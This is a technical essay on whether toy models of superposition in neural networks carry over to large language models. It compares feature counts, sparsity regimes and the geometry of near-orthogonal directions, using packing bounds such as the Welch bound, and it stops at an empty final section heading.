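# Do toy models of superposition with a few dimensions describe language models with thousands?

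## The toy model, the residual stream and the question

Superposition occurs when a neural network stores more features than it has dimensions. A feature is a property of the input that the network represents, such as a passage being in French or a word naming a city. Researchers study superposition in mechanistic interpretability, the branch of AI research that tries to work out what a trained network computes by examining its internal numbers. That work would be fairly simple if each feature had its own dimension, but many researchers think that features share dimensions. Much of the detailed theory of how they share comes from experiments on very small networks, with one to thirty hidden dimensions. Language models have thousands of dimensions and may hold millions of features.

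### Features, directions and the residual stream

A layer of a neural network turns its input into a list of m numbers, called activations, where m is the width of the layer. The list is a vector, a point in a space of m dimensions. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) treats each feature as a direction in that space. If feature 1 is present with strength x₁ and feature 2 with strength x₂, the activation vector is x₁W₁ + x₂W₂, where W₁ and W₂ are the feature directions. Some of the evidence for this picture comes from word embeddings, which are vectors that represent single words. Taking the vector for "king", subtracting "man" and adding "woman" gives a vector near "queen". The way artificial neurons work is another reason to expect features to be directions. A neuron takes a weighted sum of its inputs, so it can pick out a direction in one step, whereas decoding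 a more complicated representation would take several layers.

The term "feature" is harder to define. Elhage and colleagues considered any function of the input, which seemed too broad, and any property that people can understand, which would exclude useful properties nobody has thought of yet. They wrote with a third definition in mind, a property to which a sufficiently large network would reliably devote a neuron. They conceded that this definition is slightly circular.

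A transformer, the kind of network behind current language models, splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and carries one vector for each token from layer to layer. This vector, called the residual stream, is the one of most interest here. Every layer reads it, computes something from it and adds the result back in. The residual stream therefore has to hold everything later layers will need from earlier ones, all at once in m numbers. No individual coordinate is special, because rotating the whole space and applying the opposite rotation to the weights that read from it would give the same model, so features can lie in any direction.

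A space of m dimensions has room for only m mutually perpendicular directions. When a network represents more features than that, some of their directions must overlap, and a readout along one direction also picks up part of any active feature whose direction overlaps with it. This false signal is called interference. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, a survey of the field by Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), counts overlap as superposition only if a single decoder of some stated kind can read each feature back to a stated accuracy. Without this condition, the definition would also cover networks whose directions overlap so much that their features can't be recovered.

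In a language model nobody knows the features in advance, so researchers estimate them, most often with a sparse autoencoder. This is a second, smaller network that learns to rewrite activation vectors as sums of a few directions from a large dictionary. He, Shu and colleagues (2024), in *Llama Scope*, give the basic form. An activation vector v goes in, and the autoencoder computes

f = ReLU(W_enc v + b_enc)

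v̂ = W_dec f + b_dec

where ReLU is the function that replaces negative numbers with zero. The list f is much longer than v. Training pushes v̂ towards v and at the same time penalises active entries in f, or simply keeps the k largest entries and sets the others to zero. Each column of W_dec is then a candidate feature direction, and the matching entry of f measures how strongly that feature is present. The method takes for granted that activations really are sparse sums of directions. He and colleagues mention published counterexamples to that assumption and keep it as a working framework.

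### The toy model

Elhage and colleagues wanted a network whose features they knew, so they made the features up. Each input is a list x of n numbers, one per feature. The number xᵢ is zero with probability S, the sparsity, and otherwise falls anywhere between 0 and 1 with equal likelihood. A feature's firing probability is therefore p = 1 − S, and an average input has E = np active features. The network squeezes these n numbers into m numbers, with m smaller than n, and tries to rebuild the original list:

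h = Wx

x′ = ReLU(Wᵀh + b) = ReLU(WᵀWx + b)

The matrix W has one column for each feature, and column Wᵢ is the direction of feature i in the hidden space. Training adjusts W and b to reduce the squared error, in which each feature counts according to an importance Iᵢ that the experimenters choose:

L = Σₓ Σᵢ Iᵢ (xᵢ − x′ᵢ)²

The made-up data reflect three beliefs about real data: most features are rarely active, there are more useful features than neurons, and some features matter more than others. A particular famous person, for instance, comes up in very few of the tokens a language model reads. In one experiment with 20 features and 5 dimensions, feature i had an importance of 0.7^i, so the tenth feature's importance was about 0.03.

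The network's first step is linear because the hypothesis under study is that features are directions. The network reads the features back with Wᵀ, the transpose of the matrix that wrote them, so each feature is written and read along the same single direction. The bias b lets the network output the average value of a feature it does not store, and a negative bias can cancel small amounts of noise. The final ReLU stands in for the activation function that a real network would apply when using the features. Together, Wᵀ, the bias and the ReLU recover the features in one step, which makes them a weak decoder compared with the iterative methods that engineers use to recover sparse signals.

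Writing out a single output shows where interference enters:

x′ᵢ = ReLU(‖Wᵢ‖² xᵢ + Σⱼ≠ᵢ (Wᵢ·Wⱼ) xⱼ + bᵢ)

The first term is the feature's own signal. The sum collects a contribution from every other active feature, in proportion to the overlap of its direction with Wᵢ. Without the ReLU, as Elhage and colleagues show by adapting an older analysis of linear networks, the training problem comes down to two competing costs:

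Σᵢ Iᵢ (1 − ‖Wᵢ‖²)² + Σᵢ≠ⱼ Iⱼ (Wⱼ·Wᵢ)²

The first loss term falls as the network represents more features, and the second rises as their directions overlap. In the linear case, storing more than m features never lowers the total loss, so the network keeps the m most important ones.

The ReLU changes this because it makes half of the interference harmless. Suppose that feature j is active, feature i is not, and their directions point away from each other. The false signal in the readout of feature i is then negative, and the ReLU sets it to zero, which is the correct value. For two features in one dimension, Shi and colleagues report that a ReLU decoder recovers both almost perfectly as they become rarer, while every linear decoder leaves at least half of each feature's variance unexplained.

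### Five features in two dimensions

The best-known example has five features of unequal importance and two hidden dimensions, so one can draw the directions on paper. Elhage and colleagues trained the same network on data with different levels of sparsity and found three outcomes.

When every feature is always active, the network represents only the two most important features, in perpendicular directions. The columns of W for the other three shrink to zero, and the bias outputs their average values.

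At 80% sparsity the network stores four features as two antipodal pairs, each made of two directions that point opposite ways, and drops the fifth and least important feature. One pair in one dimension shows why this works. Suppose the directions are +1 and −1, there is no bias, and the two features have values a and c. The hidden number is a − c, and the readouts are ReLU(a − c) and ReLU(c − a). If only one feature is active, both readouts are exactly right. If both are active, each readout is wrong by the smaller of the two values. For equally important features, the expected squared error of the pair is p²/3, where p is the probability that a feature is active. Keeping one feature perfectly and replacing the other by its average gives an error of p/3 − p²/4. With p = 1 the pair's error is four times that of dropping a feature (0.33 against 0.08), and with p = 0.2 it is less than a quarter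 as large (0.013 against 0.057). The paper calls this kind of switch between solutions a phase change.

At 90% sparsity all five features get a direction, and the directions form a regular pentagon. Neighbouring directions are 72 degrees apart, which gives an overlap of about 0.31 for directions of length one, and features two places apart overlap by about −0.81. The ReLU removes the negative overlaps when one feature is active alone, but the two neighbours of an active feature each receive a false positive signal of 0.31 times its value, so there is some error on every input that has an active feature. For equally important features that are active one at a time, the pentagon with no bias has an average squared error of 0.064, only slightly below the 0.067 for two antipodal pairs with the fifth feature discarded.

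A slightly negative bias reduces the false signals, and longer direction vectors make up for the same reduction in the true signal. In the extreme case, with ‖Wᵢ‖² at 1.45 and the bias at −0.45, a feature active alone at full strength reads as exactly 1 and its neighbours read as 0. But weak values shrink, so a feature at half strength reads as 0.28 and anything below about 0.31 reads as 0. The trained networks learn a less extreme version of this solution.

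Rarity also helps because the arithmetic above assumes that features are seldom active together. With five features, two or more are active in 26% of inputs at 80% sparsity and in 8% at 90% sparsity.

### How large the gap is

Most current language models are too large for anyone to draw their feature directions. Moonshot AI's model card for *Kimi K3*, a 2026 open-weight model with 2.8 trillion parameters and 93 layers, lists a hidden dimension of 7,168. That is 3,584 times the width of the pentagon network and about 240 times the width of the 30-dimensional network Elhage and colleagues used to study geometry. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) gives the same width for the larger of its two models and 4,096 for the smaller.

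In these newer models the residual stream is no longer exactly the running sum that textbooks describe. DeepSeek-V4 carries four parallel vectors for each token, and each layer reads a weighted mixture of them. In the larger model, the four vectors hold 28,672 numbers in total and the mixture holds 7,168. Raschka's *LLM Architecture Gallery* lists several other open models released since August 2026 that also use four streams. *Low-Rank Attention Residuals* (2026) describes a different design in Kimi K3, whose layers choose among up to nine stored vectors, which hold the input, summaries of earlier blocks of layers, and the progress of the current block. In all these designs, what a layer reads still has a well-defined width, but the model can carry more past a layer than that width suggests. The toy model has no counterpart to this.

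The size of a published dictionary is the closest thing to a count of a model's features. *Qwen-Scope* (2026), a collection of sparse autoencoders from the Qwen team at Alibaba, covers every layer of seven models.

| Network | Width m | Features in the data, or dictionary entries | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pentagon network | 2 | 5 | 2.5 |
| Toy network in the geometry study | 30 | 400 | 13 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 5,120 | about 80,000 | 16 |
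| Llama-3.1-8B | 4,096 | about 130,000 | 32 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 2,048 | about 130,000 | 64 |

Larger dictionaries exist for models whose makers have not published the width. He and colleagues list one with 34 million entries for Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet and one with 16 million for OpenAI's GPT-4.

None of these figures is a count of features. Researchers choose the size of a sparse autoencoder's dictionary before training it, and in Qwen-Scope they also fix the number of active entries at 50 or 100 per token. An autoencoder can split one feature of the model into several entries, and it can miss rare features. Shi and colleagues also cite work in which dictionaries whose directions had barely moved from their random starting points scored close to fully trained ones on several standard tests. The case that n is very large rests partly on an observation by Elhage and colleagues that language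 models contain information about people of modest fame, including Elhage and colleagues themselves. Such people presumably appear in far fewer than one in a million tokens. If facts that rare each have a direction, the features must greatly outnumber the dimensions.

The two settings differ in sparsity as well as in size. Each feature in the pentagon network is active in one input out of ten, so an input has 0.5 active features on average. The Qwen3.5-27B dictionary has 100 active entries per token, and each entry is active on about one token in 800 on average. Individual features are much rarer, but many are active at once, so the approximation that explained the pentagon, one active feature at a time, does not hold for any token in the larger model.

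### What it would mean for the toy model to extrapolate

Elhage and colleagues reasoned that, because their toy models are neural networks, neural networks must show these effects in at least some conditions, but they found it "very unclear what to generalize to real networks". Their intuition was that superposition itself would carry over, along with the mixture of neurons that respond to one feature and neurons that respond to several. They called the geometry and the learning dynamics "much more uncertain", and thought there was a good chance that the neat geometric figures were partly a peculiarity of the toy models.

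Their main evidence for the toy model's relevance was that real networks contain polysemantic neurons, which respond to several unrelated features. A variant of the toy model with a ReLU on its hidden layer has such neurons too. In the image-recognition network InceptionV1, they become more common in later layers, where features are plausibly rarer, which also fits the theory. This evidence is weaker than it looks because polysemantic neurons can appear without superposition. Shi and colleagues point out that this happens when perpendicular feature directions are rotated away from the neurons' axes. Observations of neurons are also of little use for understanding the residual stream, whose coordinates have no special status.

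Whether the toy model extrapolates to language models depends on what "extrapolates" means. It could mean that the same arrangements of directions, such as antipodal pairs and pentagons, appear somewhere among a language model's 7,168 dimensions. This is a strong claim, and the sizes above already count against its simplest version. Pentagons in separate planes hold 2.5 features per dimension. If even a fifth of the entries in a 64-to-1 dictionary are real features, the language model holds about 13 per dimension, which requires a much more crowded arrangement.

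It could instead mean that the same quantitative law holds. A formula for the amount of interference, or for the number of features that fit at a given sparsity, might be fitted on networks with 20 dimensions and still be accurate at 7,168. Such a law wouldn't require features to form pentagons. It could hold for directions scattered almost at random, which are nearly perpendicular in a wide space. The law could also fail even when every ingredient of the toy model is present, if the formula leaves out something that is negligible in a small network but dominant in a large one. The effect of a hundred features being active at once is an obvious candidate.

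The most modest claim is that large models face the same trade-off as toy models: representing another feature helps, overlap between features hurts, and overlap hurts less when features are rare. This could be true even if neither the geometry nor the formulas carried over to large models, but it predicts little. We cannot even infer from it whether large models have superposition, because a model wide enough to give every useful feature its own dimension would face the same trade-off and gain nothing from overlap. Elhage and colleagues left open whether superposition should disappear with enough scale, stay a constant fraction of the features represented, or grow.

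## What changes and what stays fixed when the model grows

Whether superposition should fade or spread as a network grows depends on what else changes. When all features are alike, the toy model's task depends on the width m, the number of features n, and their firing probability p. These determine the ratio n/m and the average number of active features, E = np. If we know only that a network has more dimensions, we know that m is larger but not how n/m or E has changed.

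The toy network with 400 features and 30 dimensions has about 13 features per dimension. If each feature is active in one input out of 20, an average input has 20 active features, or two for every three dimensions. If the network becomes 100 times wider and the data stay the same, the 400 features have 3,000 dimensions and superposition is unnecessary. If the number of features also grows a hundredfold and each is still active in one input out of 20, an average input has 2,000 active features, which is still two for every three dimensions. If the number of features grows a hundredfold but an average input still has 20 active features, each feature is active in one input out of 2,000, and there is one active feature for every 150 dimensions. The two networks with 40,000 features have the same width and the same number of features per dimension, but the number of active features per dimension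 differs by a factor of 100.

### The claim that size hardly matters

Elhage and colleagues introduced their geometry experiments by saying that the number of features (n) and hidden dimensions (m) "doesn't matter very much". They meant that n makes no difference as long as it is much larger than m, and that the number of features learned per dimension does not depend on m, so doubling m doubles the number of features learned. They counted learned features by adding up the squared lengths of the direction vectors, because a represented feature has a squared length near 1 and an ignored feature has one near 0.

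The claim assumes that all features are equally important, equally rare and independent of one another, and that p is the same before and after the doubling. It concerns only the count, so the arrangement of the directions could still change with size.

The count should grow in this way because two copies of a trained network can be placed side by side in perpendicular spaces, where they do not interfere. Together they store twice as many features in twice as many dimensions, each as accurately as before, so a larger network can do at least this well. Compressed sensing, the theory of recovering sparse signals from few measurements, limits how much better it can do. Recovering a list of n numbers, at most k of them non-zero, requires a width m of at least about k log(n/k), up to a constant factor. In the toy data k is roughly np, as Elhage and colleagues point out, so the required width is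 about np log(1/p). The number of features per dimension therefore cannot exceed roughly 1/(p log(1/p)), which does not depend on n or m.

If k instead stayed fixed as n grew, doubling the width would square the value of n/k that the same formula allows. This limit grows linearly with width if p is fixed and exponentially if E is fixed.

Elhage and colleagues also compared 20 features in 5 dimensions with 80 features in 20, and found essentially the same pattern, rescaled. The importance of feature i was 0.7^i in the small network and 0.9^i in the large one. Stretching the small network's curve over four times as many features would give about 0.915^i. The comparison therefore again grew the model in a particular way, keeping the ratio of features to dimensions the same and the shape of the importance curve nearly the same.

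The doubling has to stop once every feature is represented. Guo, Liu and Gore (2026) trained the toy model with 10,000 features in *Emergent Phases of Superposition*. In their approximate theory, the number of represented features per dimension is constant until every feature has a direction. In their trained networks, the number is not quite constant and peaks around that point. With 50 features active on average, the networks represented every feature by a width of 350, where n is still 29 times m. The doubling claim therefore may not apply even when n/m is large.

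### One active feature at a time

Elhage and colleagues' mathematical account of the toy model relies on p being small, and it is easy to overlook that the approximation also depends on n. They sorted the possible inputs by their number of active features, k, and wrote the loss as

L = Σₖ pᵏ (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ᵏ Lₖ

where Lₖ is the total expected error over all possible sets of k active features. As p approaches zero with n fixed, the terms for k = 0 and k = 1 dominate. L₀ only penalises positive biases, which leaves the loss on inputs with a single active feature:

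L₁ = Σᵢ ∫₀¹ Iᵢ (x − ReLU(‖Wᵢ‖² x + bᵢ))² dx + Σᵢ≠ⱼ ∫₀¹ Iⱼ ReLU((Wⱼ·Wᵢ) x + bⱼ)² dx

The first sum is the error on the active feature itself, and the second is the false signal that the active feature causes in the inactive ones. Each term in the second sum involves the overlap between only one pair of features. A negative overlap adds no error unless the bias is positive.

Dropping the other terms is safe only if few inputs have two or more active features. The probability of exactly two, divided by the probability of exactly one, is

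(n − 1)p / (2(1 − p)) ≈ E/2

so E has to be small, and a small p does not guarantee this. In one of the five-feature experiments, Elhage and colleagues set p to 0.05, which makes E = 0.25. Of the inputs with any active feature, 90% have exactly one, and the approximation is reasonable. With 400 features at the same p, inputs with two active features outnumber those with one by more than ten to one. Only about one input in 37 million has fewer than two. To bring E back down to 0.25, each of the 400 features would have to be active in just one input out of 1,600.

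The number of features active together can matter far more than the width. Elhage and colleagues remark that a network which only needs to represent one item at a time can tolerate extreme superposition. Two dimensions are then enough for any number of features, provided each is either absent or at full strength. Suppose 1,000 directions are spaced evenly around a circle, each with a squared length of about 51,000, and the bias exactly cancels the overlap between neighbours. When one feature is active, it reads as 1 and the other 999 read as 0. But when two neighbouring features are active together, each reads as about 51,000 instead of 1.

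The pentagon has the same weakness in a milder form. The extreme version of its solution makes no errors when a single feature is active at full strength. But when two neighbours of an inactive feature are both at full strength, their false signals add up, and the inactive feature reads as 0.45. If two features two places apart are both at full strength, their negative overlap, which is harmless when only one is active, makes both read as 0. Such errors are tolerable when 2% of inputs have more than one active feature, as in the five-feature experiment. With E in the tens, nearly every input has many active features, and a solution that minimises L₁ may be a poor one. Raising E from 0.25 to 50 would therefore change the problem more than going from 2 dimensions to 2,000.

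Elhage and colleagues found that features in their toy networks often form small groups in perpendicular subspaces, so a feature receives interference only from its own group. In an antipodal pair at p = 0.05, an active feature's partner is active 5% of the time, no matter how many other features the network stores. A network with 20 active features could consist of many small networks that each have at most one active feature on most inputs. The doubling claim could therefore hold in the 400-feature network even though the one-feature approximation fails for the network as a whole.

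But the answer depends on the groups staying small. To store 13 or more features per dimension, a network needs much larger groups than pairs and pentagons. *The Persian Rug* (Cowsik, Dolev and Infanger, 2024) also found that in large trained networks no small set of overlaps accounts for most of the interference.

### Two large-system limits

Physicists often study a system with very many parts by letting the number of parts go to infinity, which is called the thermodynamic limit. Irregularities in the individual parts then average out, and a few totals describe the whole. Cowsik and colleagues and Guo and colleagues both use the term, but for different kinds of growth.

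Cowsik and colleagues let n grow while p and m/n stay fixed. One could call this the proportional limit, since m and E both grow in proportion to n. The number of active features per dimension, E/m, therefore stays the same, so the doubling claim applies to this kind of growth. They contrast this with an earlier analysis by Chen and colleagues, who assumed exactly one active feature per input and derived part of their results for two hidden dimensions. Cowsik and colleagues trained networks with 128 to 8,192 features over a wide range of p and m/n. In one example with 512 features and p = 0.045, an average input has about 23 active features. Size still matters somewhat, because the smallest networks treated identical features unevenly when p and m/n were both small, and this unevenness faded as n grew.

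Guo and colleagues work in the limit 1 ≪ E, m ≪ n, where ≪ means "is much smaller than". E and m are both large, but n is so much larger that p and m/n approach zero. In this sparse limit, each feature is rarely active, but many features are active at once. Adding or removing one dimension makes no visible difference, so the width m behaves like a continuous quantity. The limit doesn't specify how E compares with m, and they find that behaviour changes at a width several times larger than E.

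The limits are compatible. Cowsik and colleagues also study the case p ≪ m/n ≪ 1, and multiplying by n gives E ≪ m ≪ n, which is part of the sparse limit. In one set of experiments, Guo and colleagues similarly increase n at fixed p and then lower p, using a variant of the toy model whose direction vectors all have the same length. According to their formula, loss curves plotted against m/n for different values of n should coincide at a given p once n is large enough. They could not train networks large enough to see this directly, so they extrapolated from the sizes they had. The loss is therefore still not quite at its limit in networks with thousands of features.

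### Where the experiments and a language model lie

The table gives the quantities that distinguish these regimes for each of the main experiments. The last two rows are based on the sparse autoencoders that He and colleagues trained on the residual stream of Llama-3.1-8B, with dictionary entries as a proxy for features.

| Setting | n | m | p | E |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two features in one dimension | 2 | 1 | 0.01 to 1 | 0.02 to 2 |
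| Five features in two dimensions | 5 | 2 | 0.05 | 0.25 |
| Features of unequal importance | 80 | 20 | varied | 80p |
| Geometry study | 400 | 30 | varied | 400p |
| Cowsik and colleagues | 128 to 8,192 | varied | varied | np (23 in the example above) |
| Guo and colleagues, main runs | 10,000 | varied | 0.005 | 50 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, smaller dictionary | about 33,000 | 4,096 | about 0.0015 | about 50 |
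| Llama-3.1-8B, larger dictionary | about 130,000 | 4,096 | about 0.0004 | about 50 |

Guo and colleagues also trained networks with 1,000 to 65,536 features and widths from 10 to 16,384. Their largest networks are wider than Llama-3.1-8B, although they are far simpler and their features are synthetic.

The match between an E of 50 in the toy model and an E of 50 in Llama is partly a coincidence, because He and colleagues chose the number 50 before training their autoencoders. Autoencoders trained with a penalty on active entries had about 150 of them on the same layers, and their reconstructions were no better, so the choice of method alone changes the estimate of E by a factor of three. Fifty entries also leave out some of the information the language model uses. When He and colleagues replaced the activations at one middle layer with the larger dictionary's reconstruction, the model's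 loss rose by 0.162.

The estimate of n is no firmer, since He and colleagues also chose the dictionary sizes. The larger dictionary had an entry specific to Brexit, while the closest entry in the smaller ones covered historical movements in general, so an even larger dictionary would probably capture more features. Dictionary size can also overstate n, because they regarded it as normal for about 10% of entries not to fire once in 100,000 tokens, and some of these entries are failures of training. The values of p in the table are averages over entries that vary widely, with a few firing on more than a tenth of all tokens.

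Even so, the estimates are good enough to rule out the one-feature regime. If the true E were only 5, a tenth of the estimate, and features were independent, only about 4% of tokens would have fewer than two active features. If E were 500, there would still be eight dimensions for every active feature. As far as these numbers can be trusted, Llama has many features active at once, several times as many dimensions as active features, and more features in total than dimensions. This resembles the sparse limit much more than the pentagon.

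The doubling claim may not apply to language models, because it assumes that the added features are as common as those already stored. In text, a wider model presumably adds mostly rarer features, because smaller models already represent the common ones. If, for example, the i-th most common feature fires with a probability proportional to 1/i, going from 100,000 features to a million raises E by only 19%, while the average p falls to about an eighth of its former value. This kind of growth is much closer to holding E fixed than p, so experiments at constant p are a poor guide to how many more features a language model of twice the width would store.

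## Near-orthogonal directions in low and high dimensions

The usual explanation of how a language model could hold far more features than it has dimensions is that a high-dimensional space has room for many nearly perpendicular directions. The overlap of two unit vectors is their dot product, which equals the cosine of the angle between them. Near-orthogonal directions have a small but nonzero overlap. How many of them fit depends on how small the overlaps must be, and on whether that limit applies to the average pair or to every pair.

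### Two random directions

Take two unit vectors u and v that point in independent random directions in m dimensions. Rotating the space changes no angles, so we can turn it until u lies along the first axis. The overlap u·v is then the first coordinate of v. The squares of the m coordinates of v add up to 1, and because no axis is special, each square has the same average, 1/m. The overlap itself is as likely to be positive as negative, so it averages zero. Its typical size, the square root of its mean square, is

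√(mean of (u·v)²) = 1/√m

This is 0.71 for m = 2, 0.18 for m = 30 and 0.016 for m = 4,096.

The distribution of the angle θ between two random directions also changes shape with the number of dimensions, m. Cai, Fan and Jiang (2013), in *Distributions of Angles in Random Packing on Spheres*, give its exact density, which is proportional to (sin θ)^(m−2). In two dimensions this is constant, so a random pair is as likely to be nearly parallel as nearly perpendicular. As m grows, the angles concentrate around 90 degrees, and from about five dimensions on they closely follow a normal distribution. The standard deviation is about 11 degrees in 30 dimensions and 0.9 degrees in 4,096.

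In two dimensions, 94% of random pairs of directions have a cosine similarity above 0.1 or below −0.1. In 30 dimensions 59% do, and in 4,096 dimensions only about one pair in 7 billion does.

### The Johnson–Lindenstrauss lemma and the packing result

Elhage and colleagues wrote that an m-dimensional space can hold about exp(m) almost orthogonal vectors, and referred readers to the Johnson–Lindenstrauss lemma. The lemma is about something else, namely compressing data without distorting distances. Luisto (2025), in *A short survey on almost orthogonal vectors*, states it as follows. Take any n points in a space of any dimension, and any ε between 0 and 1. If m is greater than 8 ln(n)/ε², there is a linear map L into m dimensions such that, for every pair of points,

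(1 − ε)‖xᵢ − xⱼ‖² ≤ ‖Lxᵢ − Lxⱼ‖² ≤ (1 + ε)‖xᵢ − xⱼ‖²

Published proofs use different constants, and Luisto lists values from 8 to 200. The original dimension doesn't appear in the condition. With the constant 8 and ε = 0.1, one can compress 10,000 images of a million pixels each to about 7,000 numbers per image, and ten million such images would need only about 13,000 numbers each.

The lemma can be used to find near-orthogonal directions, but inefficiently. When the points are perpendicular unit vectors together with the origin, the map roughly preserves the vectors' lengths (their distances from the origin) and the distances between them, so dot products that started at zero stay within about 2ε of zero. Luisto calculates that in 768 dimensions, the width of the smallest GPT-2 model, the lemma guarantees only about 13 directions with overlaps of up to roughly a third, although 768 perpendicular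 directions exist. The guarantee is weak because the lemma has to work for every possible set of points and preserve all their distances.

Discussions of superposition usually rely on the packing result, which is that exponentially many vectors fit in m dimensions if every pair may overlap by up to ε. A blog post, *There are exponentially many vectors with small inner product*, gives a short proof. Coin flips set each coordinate of n vectors to either +1/√m or −1/√m. The overlap of two such vectors is the average of m independent terms, each +1 or −1, and the probability that it exceeds ε in absolute value is at most 2 exp(−mε²/2). There are fewer than n²/2 pairs, so the expected number of pairs that exceed the limit is below n² exp(−mε²/2). When n is at most exp(mε²/4), the expected number is less than one, so at least one outcome of the coin flips has no such pair.

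The exponent contains mε², so the guaranteed number of vectors depends on the allowed overlap ε as well as the dimension m. In 4,096 dimensions, the formula guarantees 13 vectors for ε = 0.05, about 28,000 for ε = 0.1 and about 6 × 10¹⁷ for ε = 0.2. In 30 dimensions, it guarantees only one vector for ε = 0.1. If ε shrinks in proportion to 1/√m, as the typical random overlap does, mε² stays constant and adding dimensions does not increase the guaranteed number. A language model therefore has room for exponentially many features only if it can tolerate overlaps several times larger than the typical random one.

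The sign of the overlap also matters. According to the same blog post, at most 2m vectors in m dimensions can have no positive overlaps. The m axes and their opposites, which are the antipodal pairs of the toy model, reach this limit. In a plane the limit is four, so storing a fifth feature there requires some positive overlap.

### The Welch bound

The packing result guarantees that many directions fit. The Welch bound is a limit in the other direction, on how small the overlaps can be. For n unit vectors in m dimensions, with n greater than m, the largest absolute overlap is at least

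√((n − m)/(m(n − 1)))

When n is much larger than m, this is about 1/√m.

The proof uses the n × n matrix of overlaps, WᵀW, which has ones on its diagonal. Its eigenvalues add up to n, because their sum equals the sum of the diagonal. At most m of them are non-zero, because the vectors lie in m dimensions. The sum of the squares of m numbers with a fixed total is smallest when the numbers are equal, so the squared eigenvalues add up to at least n²/m. This sum equals the sum of all the squared entries in the matrix. Subtracting n for the diagonal and dividing by the n(n − 1) other entries gives a mean squared overlap of at least (n − m)/(m(n − 1)). The largest overlap is at least the square root of this mean.

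The Welch bound on the largest overlap thus follows from a bound on the mean square overlap. A set of unit vectors reaches the minimum mean square when the non-zero eigenvalues are all equal, which makes it a tight frame. For the largest overlap to reach the bound too, every pair must have the same absolute overlap. Ivanitskiy, Jasper and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition*, call such a set an equiangular tight frame and illustrate it with three colours stored in a plane. The vectors for red, green and blue point 120 degrees apart, so every pair overlaps by −0.5. The absolute value, 0.5, equals the Welch bound for three vectors in two dimensions.

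An equiangular tight frame in m-dimensional real space can have at most m(m + 1)/2 vectors. Each vector w defines a symmetric m × m matrix wwᵀ. When all the absolute overlaps are equal and less than one, these matrices are linearly independent, so there can be no more of them than the dimension of the space of symmetric matrices, which is m(m + 1)/2. The limit is 3 vectors for m = 2, 465 for m = 30 and 8,390,656 for m = 4,096.

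For most combinations of n and m below the limit, no such frame exists. Finding the best arrangement is difficult even when there are only a few more vectors than dimensions. *Nearly orthogonal vectors and small antipodal spherical codes* (2018) considers m + r vectors in m dimensions, with r fixed and m large. The answer depends on whether r(r + 1)/2 equiangular lines exist in r dimensions, and the paper solves the problem for r = 1, 2, 3, 7 and 23.

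### A pentagon and a million random directions

At most three lines in a plane can be equiangular, so the pentagon's five vectors cannot be, and their overlaps are 0.31 and −0.81. Their mean squared overlap is 0.375, the minimum for five vectors in two dimensions, which makes the pentagon a tight frame. Its largest absolute overlap, 0.81, is well above the Welch bound of 0.61, but no other arrangement of five vectors in a plane has a smaller one. Five lines through a point divide 180 degrees into five angles, so at least one pair is at most 36 degrees apart and has an absolute overlap of at least 0.81.

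With five random directions, the closest two are on average only 14 degrees apart, an overlap of 0.97, while the pentagon's largest positive overlap is 0.31. The toy network's ability to distinguish its features therefore depends on how carefully their directions are arranged.

A million random directions in 4,096 dimensions typically overlap by 0.016, but they form about 500 billion pairs, so even very unlikely overlaps occur somewhere. According to Cai and colleagues, the largest overlap among n random directions is roughly √(4 ln(n)/m) when m is large and ln(n) is much smaller than m. Here that gives 0.12, and the smaller terms in their result bring it down to about 0.11, so even the closest pair is about 84 degrees apart. About 70 of the 500 billion pairs overlap by more than 0.1.

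### How much a clever arrangement gains

Results like these suggest that random placement is close to the best possible in high dimensions, so a network would gain little by arranging its directions carefully. One version of the argument starts with vectors on a sphere, each surrounded by a cap in which a second vector would overlap with it by more than ε. A cap covers very roughly exp(−mε²/2) of the sphere, so about exp(mε²/2) vectors should fill it. It follows that n vectors must have overlaps of about √(2 ln(n)/m), or 0.08 for a million vectors in 4,096 dimensions. A random direction has roughly the same overlap with its nearest neighbour among a million, so by this argument a more careful arrangement would not reduce it.

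The conclusion is right for the mean squared overlap, but it depends on the number of directions per dimension and has little to do with width. Random directions have a mean squared overlap of 1/m. The minimum possible value is (n − m)/(n − 1) times that, a factor close to one whenever n is much larger than m. With 32 directions per dimension, as in the larger Llama dictionary, the root-mean-square overlap of random directions is 1.6% above the minimum. For 400 directions in 30 dimensions it is 4% above, and for 64 directions in a plane it is less than 1% above.

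For the largest overlap, the conclusion is wrong. Each vector has to stay out of the other vectors' caps, but the caps may overlap, so counting them gives a lower bound on how many vectors fit, not an upper bound. Only caps of half the angular radius have to be disjoint, and counting those gives an upper bound that is far too high to be useful. Luisto obtains a bound of about 10¹³⁴ vectors for ε = 0.1 in 768 dimensions. For exactly perpendicular vectors, the same method gives about 10¹¹⁷, although the true maximum is 768.

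Carefully arranged directions can overlap much less than random ones. *Association schemes related to universally optimal configurations* (Abdukhalikov, Bannai and Suda, 2008) discusses sets of m(m + 2)/2 unit vectors in m dimensions in which every overlap is either 0 or ±1/√m. Mathematicians know how to build these sets only when m is a power of four, such as 4,096. In 4,096 dimensions, the set has 8,392,704 vectors, which form 2,049 groups of perpendicular axes. The first group can be the ordinary coordinate axes, and every coordinate of the other vectors is then +1/64 or −1/64. The largest overlap in the whole set is 1/64, or 0.016, compared with about 0.12 for the same number of random directions. The set can be slightly larger than the limit for equiangular tight frames because its overlaps have two different absolute values.

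| Directions and width | Typical overlap, random | Welch bound | Largest overlap, random | Largest overlap, best arrangement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 in 2 | 0.71 | 0.61 | about 0.99 | 0.81 |
| 400 in 30 | 0.18 | 0.18 | about 0.7 | 0.18 or more |
| 1,000,000 in 4,096 | 0.016 | 0.016 | about 0.11 | 0.016 |

The overlaps in the table are absolute values, so nearly opposite directions have a large overlap. In the last row, the best arrangement is any million vectors from the construction.

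Compared with random placement, careful arrangement can cut the largest overlap between features by a factor of seven in 4,096 dimensions, but only from 0.99 to 0.81 in the plane. The overlaps left by random placement are also much smaller in 4,096 dimensions, where a few pairs have an overlap of 0.11, than in the plane, where some features are almost indistinguishable. Whether an overlap of 0.11 matters depends on how many features are active at once and how accurately the network must read them back.

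In signal processing, *Frame Coherence and Sparse Signal Processing* (Mixon, Bajwa and Calderbank, 2011) also measures the worst-case and average overlap of a set of vectors separately. It gives an algorithm that lowers the average without changing the worst case.

### Packing and what training finds

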